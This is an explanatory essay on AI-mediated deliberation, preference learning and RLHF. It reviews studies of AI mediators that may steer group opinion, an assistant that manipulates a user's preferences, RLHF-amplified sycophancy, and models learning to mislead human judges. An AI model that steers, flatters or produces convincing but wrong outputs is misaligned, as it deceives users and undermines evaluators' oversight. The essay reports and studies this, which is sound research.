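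Tessler and colleagues' other measure was agreement, calculated as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. A 4–1 split scores 60 and a 3–2 split scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one member joining the majority in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Members of a comparison group read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. They didn't discuss the opinions, so the result doesn't show that the AI does better than an ordinary conversation. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on AI. In an exploratory analysis, members' views converged by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement won.

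People can also endorse a group statement without having changed their minds. After two-thirds of the discussions, participants said that the final statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph, but they reported moving closer to the group after only 30%. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" means claims that people accept for the purposes of the conversation but need not deeply believe. A developer who treated the statement as each member's own preference would overstate how much the members agreed.

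Some critics doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a range of opinions, including a disagreement that people accept as settled. But they trained their system to maximise endorsement, and people may find it easier to endorse a vague statement than one that spells out what divides them.

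### Does the mediator's own slant affect the result?

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, which allowed the researchers to see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. On five questions, they did:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
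| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

If separate groups independently reach the same view, they may have found good reasons for it. But these groups all had the same AI mediator, and a slant in the AI could have moved them all in the same direction. Four of the five shifts were towards positions more common on the political left, and the fifth was towards one more common on the right.

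To check for slant, the researchers measured how often the AI's statements leaned further towards agreeing with a position than the group's middle opinion did. They then tested whether groups that received more of these statements moved further towards agreement. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (0.11, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.25). The paper's summary concludes that the shifts were not due to bias in the AI. That is too strong, because the data are compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the estimate. The test compares groups, so it would have trouble detecting a slant that was the same in every group. It could also miss an AI that took the middle position but chose better arguments for one side.

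A later experiment found more direct signs of steering. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide a real budget among charities. Each member proposed a division before a five-minute group chat and a final one after it. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, groups had no facilitator, an AI that summarised the discussion, or an AI that looked out for common problems such as agreeing too early.

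The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, possibly because groups already had an incentive to agree, since those that agreed more had more say over where the money went. But the facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis and, as the largest of many differences, is likely to overstate the true effect. The researchers also can't tell from the shift alone whether the AI favoured a cause or gave more weight to whatever was easiest to summarise.

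Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everyone, although neither the survey nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally. They also reported trusting the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the outcome. Asking people whether a mediator was fair is therefore a poor way to detect steering.

A mediator's slant may come from its training or its instructions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the political positions models express can influence users' attitudes, and that a model's position on one topic may differ from its average leaning, so a developer would have to test a mediator on each topic. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. The explanations of posts about abortion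 favoured the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model. Their mathematical model and simulations suggest that such a bias can grow as it spreads through a network of people.

### Deliberative polls and group polarisation

People have held organised discussions without AI for much longer. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a broad sample of the public, give them balanced information and bring them together. Participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts, and then answer the same survey again in private. They don't have to agree. Researchers want to find out what people would think if they were better informed and had heard from others.

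*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) analyses a poll called America in One Room. Over four days in 2019, more than 500 registered voters met in Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, healthcare, the environment and foreign policy. They rated more than 40 proposals from 0 to 10, according to Political Science Now. Before the discussions, 79% of Republicans wanted to force undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live and work in the United States; afterwards, 40% did. A control group of 844 voters who stayed at home barely changed their opinions, so chance and the news are unlikely to explain the shift.

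This was one of the most divisive proposals, and a 39-point change was not typical of the proposals discussed. The weekend also combined information, experts and conversation, so we can't tell from comparing participants with people who stayed at home how much the conversation contributed. Some of the change may have come from hearing participants talk about undocumented relatives and friends. Supporters of stricter enforcement might call those stories one-sided, since no one could introduce a person it had helped in quite the same way.

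The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, however, argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that discussion typically leaves members of a group with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. In a later experiment with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. Afterwards, most groups were more extreme and more uniform in their views, even when members answered privately.

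Sunstein gives two main reasons. People want others in the group to think well of them, so they shift their views towards the prevailing one. A group that leans one way will also mostly produce arguments for that side, which each member finds persuasive.

The second process can occur without anyone being foolish. The annotator with seven considerations in favour of medicine and three in favour of books says "medicine" about 82% of the time when three come to mind, which gives a fitted reward gap of 1.5. If talking to similar colleagues brings five to mind, she will say it about 92% of the time, and the gap rises to 2.4. If seven come to mind, she will always say it, and the fitted gap has no upper limit. Her group would seem to have polarised, although its members had only remembered more of what they already thought. But if nobody in the group knew the best argument for books, the discussion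 would make them more certain without making them better informed.

Deliberative polls probably avoid much of this because they mix people with different views, supply arguments a group might not think of, and don't ask for a joint verdict. Sunstein's groups were like-minded by design, so the two sets of results are compatible. Tessler's groups were in between. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20–26%, even though the revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group.

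A developer who lets annotators discuss their answers should therefore consider who is in each group. Annotators with the same background and instructions may resemble the groups in Colorado more than those in Dallas. Discussion also makes annotators' answers less independent, so a majority vote loses some of the advantage it has under Condorcet's theorem.

Measures of polarisation don't show whether people changed their opinions for good reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that changes of opinion after deliberation were related to how well reasoned the arguments were, and warns that standard measures may miss this, for example because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. When a task has a correct answer, researchers can measure more directly what information people have. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the best candidate. In half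 of the groups where an AI facilitated the whole group, two or three members had access to all of the best candidate's outstanding qualities, a better result than in the other conditions. For a value-laden question, researchers could similarly test whether people know the relevant facts and can state the other side's arguments, although two people who pass may still disagree.

The changes in Dallas also faded. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants moderated their attitudes in the short run but eventually went back to their old views. They may have forgotten what they had learned, or returned to friends and news sources that favoured one side. A developer who surveyed them on the last day would have collected different values from one who waited, and the fading alone doesn't show which set to use.

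## How can a bias be told from a change of mind?

Suppose a developer asks an annotator, Ruth, whether a charity should give a family medicine or books. The medicine is a cream for an itchy skin complaint that does no lasting harm. Ruth says medicine, then changes her answer to books after talking for ten minutes with an AI system that argues for them. The AI gave her no new facts about the family. It pointed out that most adults would put up with a year of itching rather than never have learned to enjoy reading. It also told her about a girl called Ana, who became a teacher because someone gave her a box of novels.

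The developer must decide which answer to train on. Ruth's second answer is better if she noticed something about reading that she had overlooked, but her first is better if Ana's story merely charmed her. Nobody can look up the right answer, but the developer could check three things: whether Ruth's answer depends on things she considers irrelevant, whether she stands by it after learning what moved her, and whether reasons changed her mind. Ruth might also have switched by chance, as people in the kidney studies often did when the choice was close, but we will assume the developer has already allowed for that.

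### Irrelevant influences

Before the conversation, the developer could ask Ruth what should make no difference to her choice. She might say the order of the options, how well the AI writes, and whether a child in an example has a name. The developer could then vary one of these and see whether answers change.

Ruth can hear the story for the first time only once, so the developer has to run this test on other people. Suppose 200 people who first chose medicine hear the AI's case. Half hear about Ana, and the other half hear the same facts about "a pupil". In the first group, 60 people switch to books, compared with 40 in the second. Ignoring chance differences between the groups, at least 20 of the 60 would not have switched without the name. If Ruth was one of the 60, the probability that she switched because of the name is therefore at least one in three. It could be as high as 1, because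 the name may also have stopped some people from switching, which would hide part of its effect.

Like Irving and Askell's résumé test, this test shows that something has gone wrong but not which answers are wrong. Ana's name may have made people exaggerate the value of reading, or "a pupil" may have kept them from imagining a real child. A change of wording can also hint at the facts, in which case people aren't wrong to respond to it.

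The test depends on Ruth's list, and people's views of what is irrelevant can shift too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox. In its usual version, people make two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
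- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Under standard decision theory, this combination is a mistake, because the options in each choice share an 89% chance of the same result ($1 million in the first, nothing in the second), and what they share shouldn't affect the decision. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Similarly, an AI system could persuade Ruth to take names off her list before telling her about Ana.

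### Standing by the answer

The developer could instead show Ruth the figures of 60 and 40 and ask whether she still chooses books. If she replies that a name shouldn't sway her and goes back to medicine, the developer has a good case for calling the switch a bias. If she says that Ana made her imagine a childhood without books, which she should have done from the start, the same influence seems to have helped her. Under this test, Ruth decides what counts as an improvement.

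A bias is hard to tell from a change of mind because the person answering has already been through the persuasion. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly but content, and she approves of what the assistant did, although the outcome would have horrified her at the start. Her approval isn't evidence that the assistant served her well, because the assistant produced that approval.

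Asking the person before the conversation has the opposite problem. Ruth might have said then that no story about one girl should influence her. If that answer settled the matter, she could learn from a story only if she had expected to. Similarly, a man brought up to despise his neighbours might say in advance that a friendship with one of them shouldn't influence him, though it later changes his mind.

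Ruth may also be wrong about what moved her. The figures describe a group, so they can't show what moved her in particular. In Wu's experiment on choice blindness, people fluently defended choices they had never made, and Ruth may likewise have afterwards invented her explanation about imagining a childhood without books. The developer could ask her again in a month, when the charm of the story has worn off. But people can forget good reasons too, as may have happened after the deliberative poll in Dallas.

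### Reasons, pressure and concealment

The developer could also look at how Ruth reached her new answer. If the AI hid that someone had told it to argue for books, or kept repeating itself until Ruth gave in to end the conversation, the developer would have grounds to discard the answer, whatever it was. This test doesn't require Ruth's approval or a correct answer to compare hers with, and much of the evidence would be in the transcript.

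But an AI system can mislead someone without lying to them or pressuring them. It may have told Ruth only true things but left out how badly children sleep when they itch, and in a consultancy nobody else is there to mention it.

The reasons in the transcript may not be what changed her mind, either. In the experiments on ChatGPT's moral advice, a recommendation without an argument influenced people about as much as one with an argument. The developer could check this by having the AI recommend books to another group without giving reasons. If about as many people switch, the reasons probably had little effect.

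People also change their minds for the better without any argument. Someone may learn more about itching from a week of looking after a child who can't stop scratching than from any debate. Ana's story is hard to classify because it is both evidence of what books can do for a child and an appeal to sympathy.

Armstrong and Mindermann try to make the distinction precise, using advertising as an example. An informative advert helps people buy what they want, while a manipulative one gets them to buy something else. An AI system that watches their purchases may then conclude that they like what they bought. On their definition, an AI overrides someone's preferences when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves those preferences badly. The manipulative advert therefore counts as overriding the buyer's preferences even if the buyer is happy. Oddly, as they acknowledge, so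 does merely failing to make an imperfect person perfectly rational. Applying the definition also requires already knowing what the person prefers.

### Why behaviour can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a developer cannot find out what Ruth prefers just by observing her, however long the observation lasts. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function describes what the person wants, and the planner describes how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

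Suppose Ruth chooses books over the itch cream, but would choose antibiotics over books for a child with pneumonia. Two explanations fit:

| Choice | Ruth picks | Rational: picks the highest reward | Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itch cream or books | Books | Cream 1, books 2 | Cream −1, books −2 |
| Antibiotics or books | Antibiotics | Antibiotics 9, books 2 | Antibiotics −9, books −2 |

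The last column describes someone who wants the opposite of what Ruth seems to want and always does whatever serves those wants worst. This description is absurd, but it predicts every choice correctly. More observation wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what Ruth would do in every situation. Asking her wouldn't help either, since her replies are behaviour too, and someone who gets everything backwards would also describe her wishes backwards. Another explanation is that Ruth wants nothing and has a planner that would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted.

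For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An AI system can't solve this problem by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, under some possible reward function it will fall short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations by applying Occam's razor, which favours simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the anti-rational explanation is about as short as the rational one. The explanation that Ruth wants nothing is close to the shortest possible, since it contains her behaviour and almost nothing else. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has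 to specify the strength of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The proof holds for any programming language that can express operations such as the reversal briefly, and ordinary languages can. They also conjecture that a realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with examples like the chocolate and the wine.

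Ruth's change of answer is a more believable example of the problem. She may care most about relieving discomfort and be easily swayed by stories, or she may care most about reading and have been slow to picture what it means to a child. Either way, she would say medicine before the conversation and books after it. To choose between these explanations, the developer has to assume that people judge well under certain conditions, such as when they are calm or when they have a real child in mind.

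### Are ordinary assumptions enough?

Every day, people work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call their result "no reason for despair". Since the proof applies to people as well as machines, they conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. If a few of these are enough, an AI system could learn the rest from data.

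Some of the necessary assumptions are uncontroversial. Assuming that people more often than not choose what they prefer rules out the anti-rational Ruth, and developers already assume this when they use the Bradley-Terry formula. Other researchers have assumed that people have particular weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred these together with the preferences. A developer could also label a few obvious cases of bias and let the system generalise from them, or compare what people do with what they approve of. When a smoker wishes he didn't smoke, the mismatch suggests that the smoking is the mistake.

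These replies seem right about clear cases. Hardly anyone thinks that a social security number should affect the price of chocolate. They are less helpful with Ruth, because assuming she is roughly rational doesn't settle how much a vivid story should count, and sensible people disagree about that. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't help either, since it doesn't distinguish a consistent bias from a preference. Carroll and colleagues call it clearly wrong as a description of people, and doubt that anyone could write a full mathematical model of human bias to replace it.

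Assumptions about rationality also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If a developer asks annotators to label biases, the labels will partly depend on where the annotators grew up.

### Is there a rational self beneath the errors?

Talk of removing Ruth's biases suggests that there is an unbiased Ruth to find. Economists who study irrational choices often make a similar assumption. When people's choices depend on irrelevant details, these economists treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to work out what the people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological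 shell.

The objection also applies to reflective equilibrium, because Irving and Askell define it as what a person would say once their biases and limits were removed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* quotes Robert Sugden's denial that a human is a rational entity inside "an error-prone psychological shell", and accepts that a method relying on human judgement has to deal with this.

Even if we corrected every error in Ruth's logic and told her every relevant fact, she might still care more about books when she pictures Ana and more about the cream when she pictures a child scratching, because neither feeling is a mistake in reasoning. There may be no answer to which gift she "really" prefers.

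However, a developer can correct mistakes without believing in a complete inner agent. If Ruth had misread "cream" as "vaccine", the developer could fix that without any theory of her true self. And not everyone who wants to correct people's preferences holds the view that Sugden attacks. *On the Econ within*, a reply by Sugden and his co-authors to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, acknowledges that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

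*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea of purified preferences by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality is about how well a person reasons, and structural rationality is about whether the person's attitudes fit together. If purifying preferences means making them fit together, it doesn't require a hidden reasoner. But Ruth could make her attitudes fit together by always choosing books or by always choosing medicine, whichever child she pictures, and coherence alone doesn't favour either choice.

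### The same arguments in a different order

If a person's views can be made coherent in more than one way, the order in which they hear the arguments may determine which set of views they reach. Suppose Ruth believes that charities should relieve suffering first, but also feels that a particular family should get books. These conflict, and she considers two examples. In one, a child is in severe pain, and relief obviously comes first. In the other, a town sells its library to buy cream for everyone with a mild itch, which seems foolish.

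If she considers the child in pain first, her principle looks secure and she decides on medicine for the family. She then explains away the library case by saying that a library serves thousands of people. If she considers the library first, she gives up the principle, decides on books, and then treats severe pain as a special case. Either way, she has heard the same arguments, her views fit together, and she has no reason to change her mind. Both outcomes are what philosophers call reflective equilibria.

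The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases affected which principles philosophers accepted, but their participants thought for minutes rather than years. After fifty more examples, the two versions of Ruth might agree. Armstrong and Mindermann note that philosophers still dispute what reflective equilibrium is and have not defined it fully enough for a machine to compute.

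A developer could accept only answers that people reach regardless of the order in which they hear the arguments. That would apply the test of irrelevant influences to the whole course of someone's reflection, and it would leave some questions without an answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects lasting disagreements between people. If the order of arguments matters, one person can also settle on different answers depending on which argument they hear first. An AI interviewer or debater that chooses the first argument would then influence which answer the person settles on.

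### Preferences that an AI can change

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical framework for this kind of influence. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single reward function to score everything. In their framework, the person's state of mind can change, partly because of what the AI does, and each state of mind has its own reward function. The same action can therefore get different scores depending on the person's state of mind.

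In one example, an AI can either show a man conspiracy theories or do nothing, and showing them turns him into a believer. His original self scores each showing at −100 and doing nothing at 10. As a believer, he scores them at 100 and −100. Over three rounds, the totals depend on which version of him does the scoring:

| Who does the scoring | Conspiracy theories every round | Nothing every round |
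|---|---|---|
| The man as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| The man as he is in each round | 100 | 30 |
| The man as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

Only the man's original self would want the AI to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to the last row, because annotators compare outputs after reading them. By the same logic, a developer who records only what Ruth says after her conversation is judging that conversation by the views it persuaded her to adopt.

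Always judging by the person's original values isn't safe either. If the man had started out as a believer, the AI would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

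The numbers alone aren't enough to choose between the rows. To show this, Carroll and colleagues keep every number in the conspiracy example and change the story. A tired woman is scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would side with the man's original self in the first story and the woman's later self in the second, but a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate them, but expect it to be very hard to collect all the relevant information from people. In the trainer example, that information would presumably include whether the AI was open about what it was doing.

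They compare eight possible targets for an AI system and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious target requires every version of the person to consider the AI's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. In both stories only doing nothing meets that requirement, so the woman stays on the sofa. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is more favourable to inaction, describing it as a safe fallback in most cases, though not for a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve one way or the other. A developer can leave Ruth's case out of the training data, but people will still ask the finished system questions like hers.

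Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider the rule about doing nothing too conservative, since AI systems that people use will influence them anyway. They propose to let an AI improve people's well-being within five limits:

- it should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values;
- the person should endorse what happened when looking back at the end;
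- the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone otherwise, for example without the AI or with a human tutor;
- the factual beliefs behind the preferences should not become less accurate;
- when the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep the person's options open.

The contented woman with the bad diet could satisfy the endorsement requirement, because the endorsement comes from the person's final state. The limit on how far preferences move guards against such cases. Suppose Ruth has an 80% chance of choosing books after talking with the AI and would have had a 30% chance otherwise. A limit of 20 percentage points would rule the conversation out. But the limit measures only the size of the change, so it would apply whether Ana's charm or the comparison between itching and reading moved her. The rule about beliefs doesn't separate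 these cases either, because the AI told Ruth nothing false, and Kanwal and Tran deliberately apply the rule to factual errors and not to moral disagreements.

Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a sketch. They ran no experiment and don't yet have a method for measuring the layers of someone's preferences or choosing the limits. They also say that comparing people with how they would have been without the AI is a poor standard when their existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. In such cases, a large change may be what the person needs. They conclude that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements, and want developers to state those decisions openly rather than leave them implicit in a system's design. Training on either of Ruth's answers involves such a decision, even if the developer thinks they are only choosing which dataset column to use.

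## What does an AI system learn from biased judgements?

Developers train AI systems on thousands of comparisons from many people, and what a system learns depends largely on whether the errors in those comparisons cancel out.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Suppose 55% of people would prefer output A to output B if they judged carefully. In one dataset, annotators click the wrong button a fifth of the time, at random. A then gets 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 53% of the votes. In a second dataset, nobody clicks the wrong button, but a phrase in the instructions makes everyone slightly less inclined to choose A. If the phrase lowers the log-odds of choosing A, ln(p/(1 − p)), from 0.20 to −0.15, A gets 46% of the votes.

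With 1,000 comparisons, chance can move either percentage by about three points, so both datasets leave some doubt about which output is ahead. With 10,000, chance moves them by only about one point, and the first dataset correctly puts A ahead while the second puts B ahead. The developer can make up for the random errors in the first dataset by collecting about 2.8 times as many comparisons. More data can't correct the bias that the phrase causes in the second, and even a million comparisons would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

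A reward model learns which features of the outputs predict annotators' votes across many pairs. Random clicks don't depend on any feature, but biases often favour a particular one, such as length or agreement with the user. The reward model can learn such a bias from thousands of examples and apply it to outputs that no annotator has seen.

Developers normally test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. If these come from the same annotators with the same instructions, they have the same bias, so the test won't reveal it. On the pair above, a reward model that wrongly prefers B would match 54% of the test votes, and one that correctly prefers A would match only 46%.

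### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu tested how much random error in its training labels a reward model can tolerate. The training data came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers with annotators' choices. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs, trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data, and tested them on pairs with the original labels.

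For the smaller model, the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong; for the larger one, this took about 33%. Accuracy was less affected, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 with 30%. It fell to the level of guessing only when half of the labels were wrong, which left no information in the data.

Accuracy held up because it depends only on which answer scores higher. In the first dataset above, the wrong clicks left A ahead but cut the fitted gap from 0.20 to 0.12. Halving every reward has the same effect in RLHF as doubling the penalty for drifting from the original model, so a developer can offset a uniform reduction in rewards by lowering that penalty.

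Two of Wu's other results are more worrying. With only 10% of labels swapped, the reward model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy changed little because nearly as many pairs went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Two models trained on the same labels from different random starts would probably disagree on some pairs too. The models also relied more on length as more labels were swapped. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random errors can therefore create a consistent bias, because a reward model gives more weight to features that are easy to detect when its labels contain less useful information.

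Wu also compared two ways of choosing which 30% of pairs to swap. Swapping the pairs with the largest reward gaps left most of the signal intact, while swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. People in the kidney studies changed their answers most often on close calls like these.

Wu introduced all these swaps deliberately, and nobody has observed annotators making errors in this way at these rates. Wu also estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already noise, because researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's annotators only about 63% of the time. Most importantly, the main swaps were random, not all in one direction. Randomly swapping 10% of the votes in the opening example leaves A with 54%, whereas moving the same number of votes from A to B would leave A with 45%.

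### How training enlarges a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what reinforcement learning does to a bias towards agreeing with the user.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before RLHF, the model agrees in 20% of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. Annotators choose the agreeing reply 59 times in 100, so its reward is 0.35 higher. For simplicity, let every agreeing reply have the same reward, and likewise every correction. By the same mechanism that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk applied to annotators under strain, training at the theoretical optimum then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.35/τ):

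| Weight of the penalty (τ) | Replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 89% |

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't prevent this, because Shapira and colleagues already assume unlimited data and a reward model that fits the annotators' judgements perfectly. But a confident model is partly protected. If it originally agreed in one reply in 10,000, the strongest training in the table would raise that to only about one in 300.

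Real replies vary in quality, and strong training can make rare, high-scoring replies common. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing replies are clumsy and score 0, and the other 5% are so charming that they score 3. Agreeing replies then average only 0.15, and mild training (τ = 1) reduces agreement from 20% to 15%. But stronger training (τ = 1/3) raises it to 83%, nearly all of it charming. A developer who tested the model after mild training would have concluded that RLHF was fixing the problem.

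Under mild training, whether agreement rises or falls depends on the log-odds of annotators choosing the agreeing reply over the correcting one, averaged across pairs. A few strong rejections can therefore outweigh many mild preferences. If annotators choose the agreeing reply by 60 to 40 in nine pairs and reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is negative, so agreement falls even though annotators preferred the agreeing reply in most pairs.

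The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so balancing the data between political sides wouldn't remove it. On a question about values, a model with this bias would tell one person that the family obviously needs medicine and another that it obviously needs books.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training with the same reward model can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

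They also derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. In the table's example, the penalty would be 0.35. This requires knowing which beliefs are false, and for the part of a question that depends on values, no one can decide that without taking a side.

### Do annotators prefer agreement?

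Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided some of the earliest direct evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the probability that annotators would prefer an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful answers.

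In another experiment, crowdworkers chose between two replies to a user with a common misconception. One explained why the user was wrong, and the other was the most persuasive of 4,096 replies that agreed with the user. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It scored the agreeing reply higher for 95% of all the misconceptions when the correction came with no explanation.

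Optimising for that reward model's scores had mixed effects, as the later theory predicts. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly praised arguments that users said they liked and repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies, the model repeated those mistakes less often. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the annotators' comparisons can't have been the only cause.

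But agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, and a preference for agreement may partly be a preference for correct answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tried to separate these two preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The table gives the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more supportive than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less supportive.

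| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares models | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak and argue that this undermines the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. Differences between the datasets support their argument, since people in one setting rewarded agreement with bad moral claims and people in another slightly penalised it. The setting seems to matter as much as any general preference for agreement.

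But the overall figures look small partly because the two answers were often equally supportive. Excluding those ties, people chose the more supportive answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which is a log-odds of about 0.35. In the earlier example, strong training turned a gap of this size into 89% agreement. Much of the preference was appropriate, because it appeared where the user was right. But a reward model may learn from those cases that agreement is good in general, and so reward agreeing with users who are wrong.

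An AI grader decided which moral claims were invalid and which were contested, so the figures in the moral columns depend partly on the grader's moral views and need some caution. Its verdicts on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority verdict of three human raters in 92% of 299 checks, but all three raters were authors of the paper.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that match it. The large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, supports this only weakly, since the three datasets also differ in their topics and instructions.

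Replacing annotators with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an AI judge whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with rules that downplayed the same values. The researchers had selected 20 values likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Wu found that AI judges also change their choices under pressure. When 13 models were told, without any new argument, that the answer they had rejected was much better, the median model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

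Some sycophancy has causes other than training on judgements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

### More convincing but no more correct

Besides agreeing with annotators, a model could win their approval by learning to make wrong answers look right, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

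Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then had people judge the results. Thirty-five people judged the answers and had three minutes to consult a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Ten students experienced in the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes and could run their own tests. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

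| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
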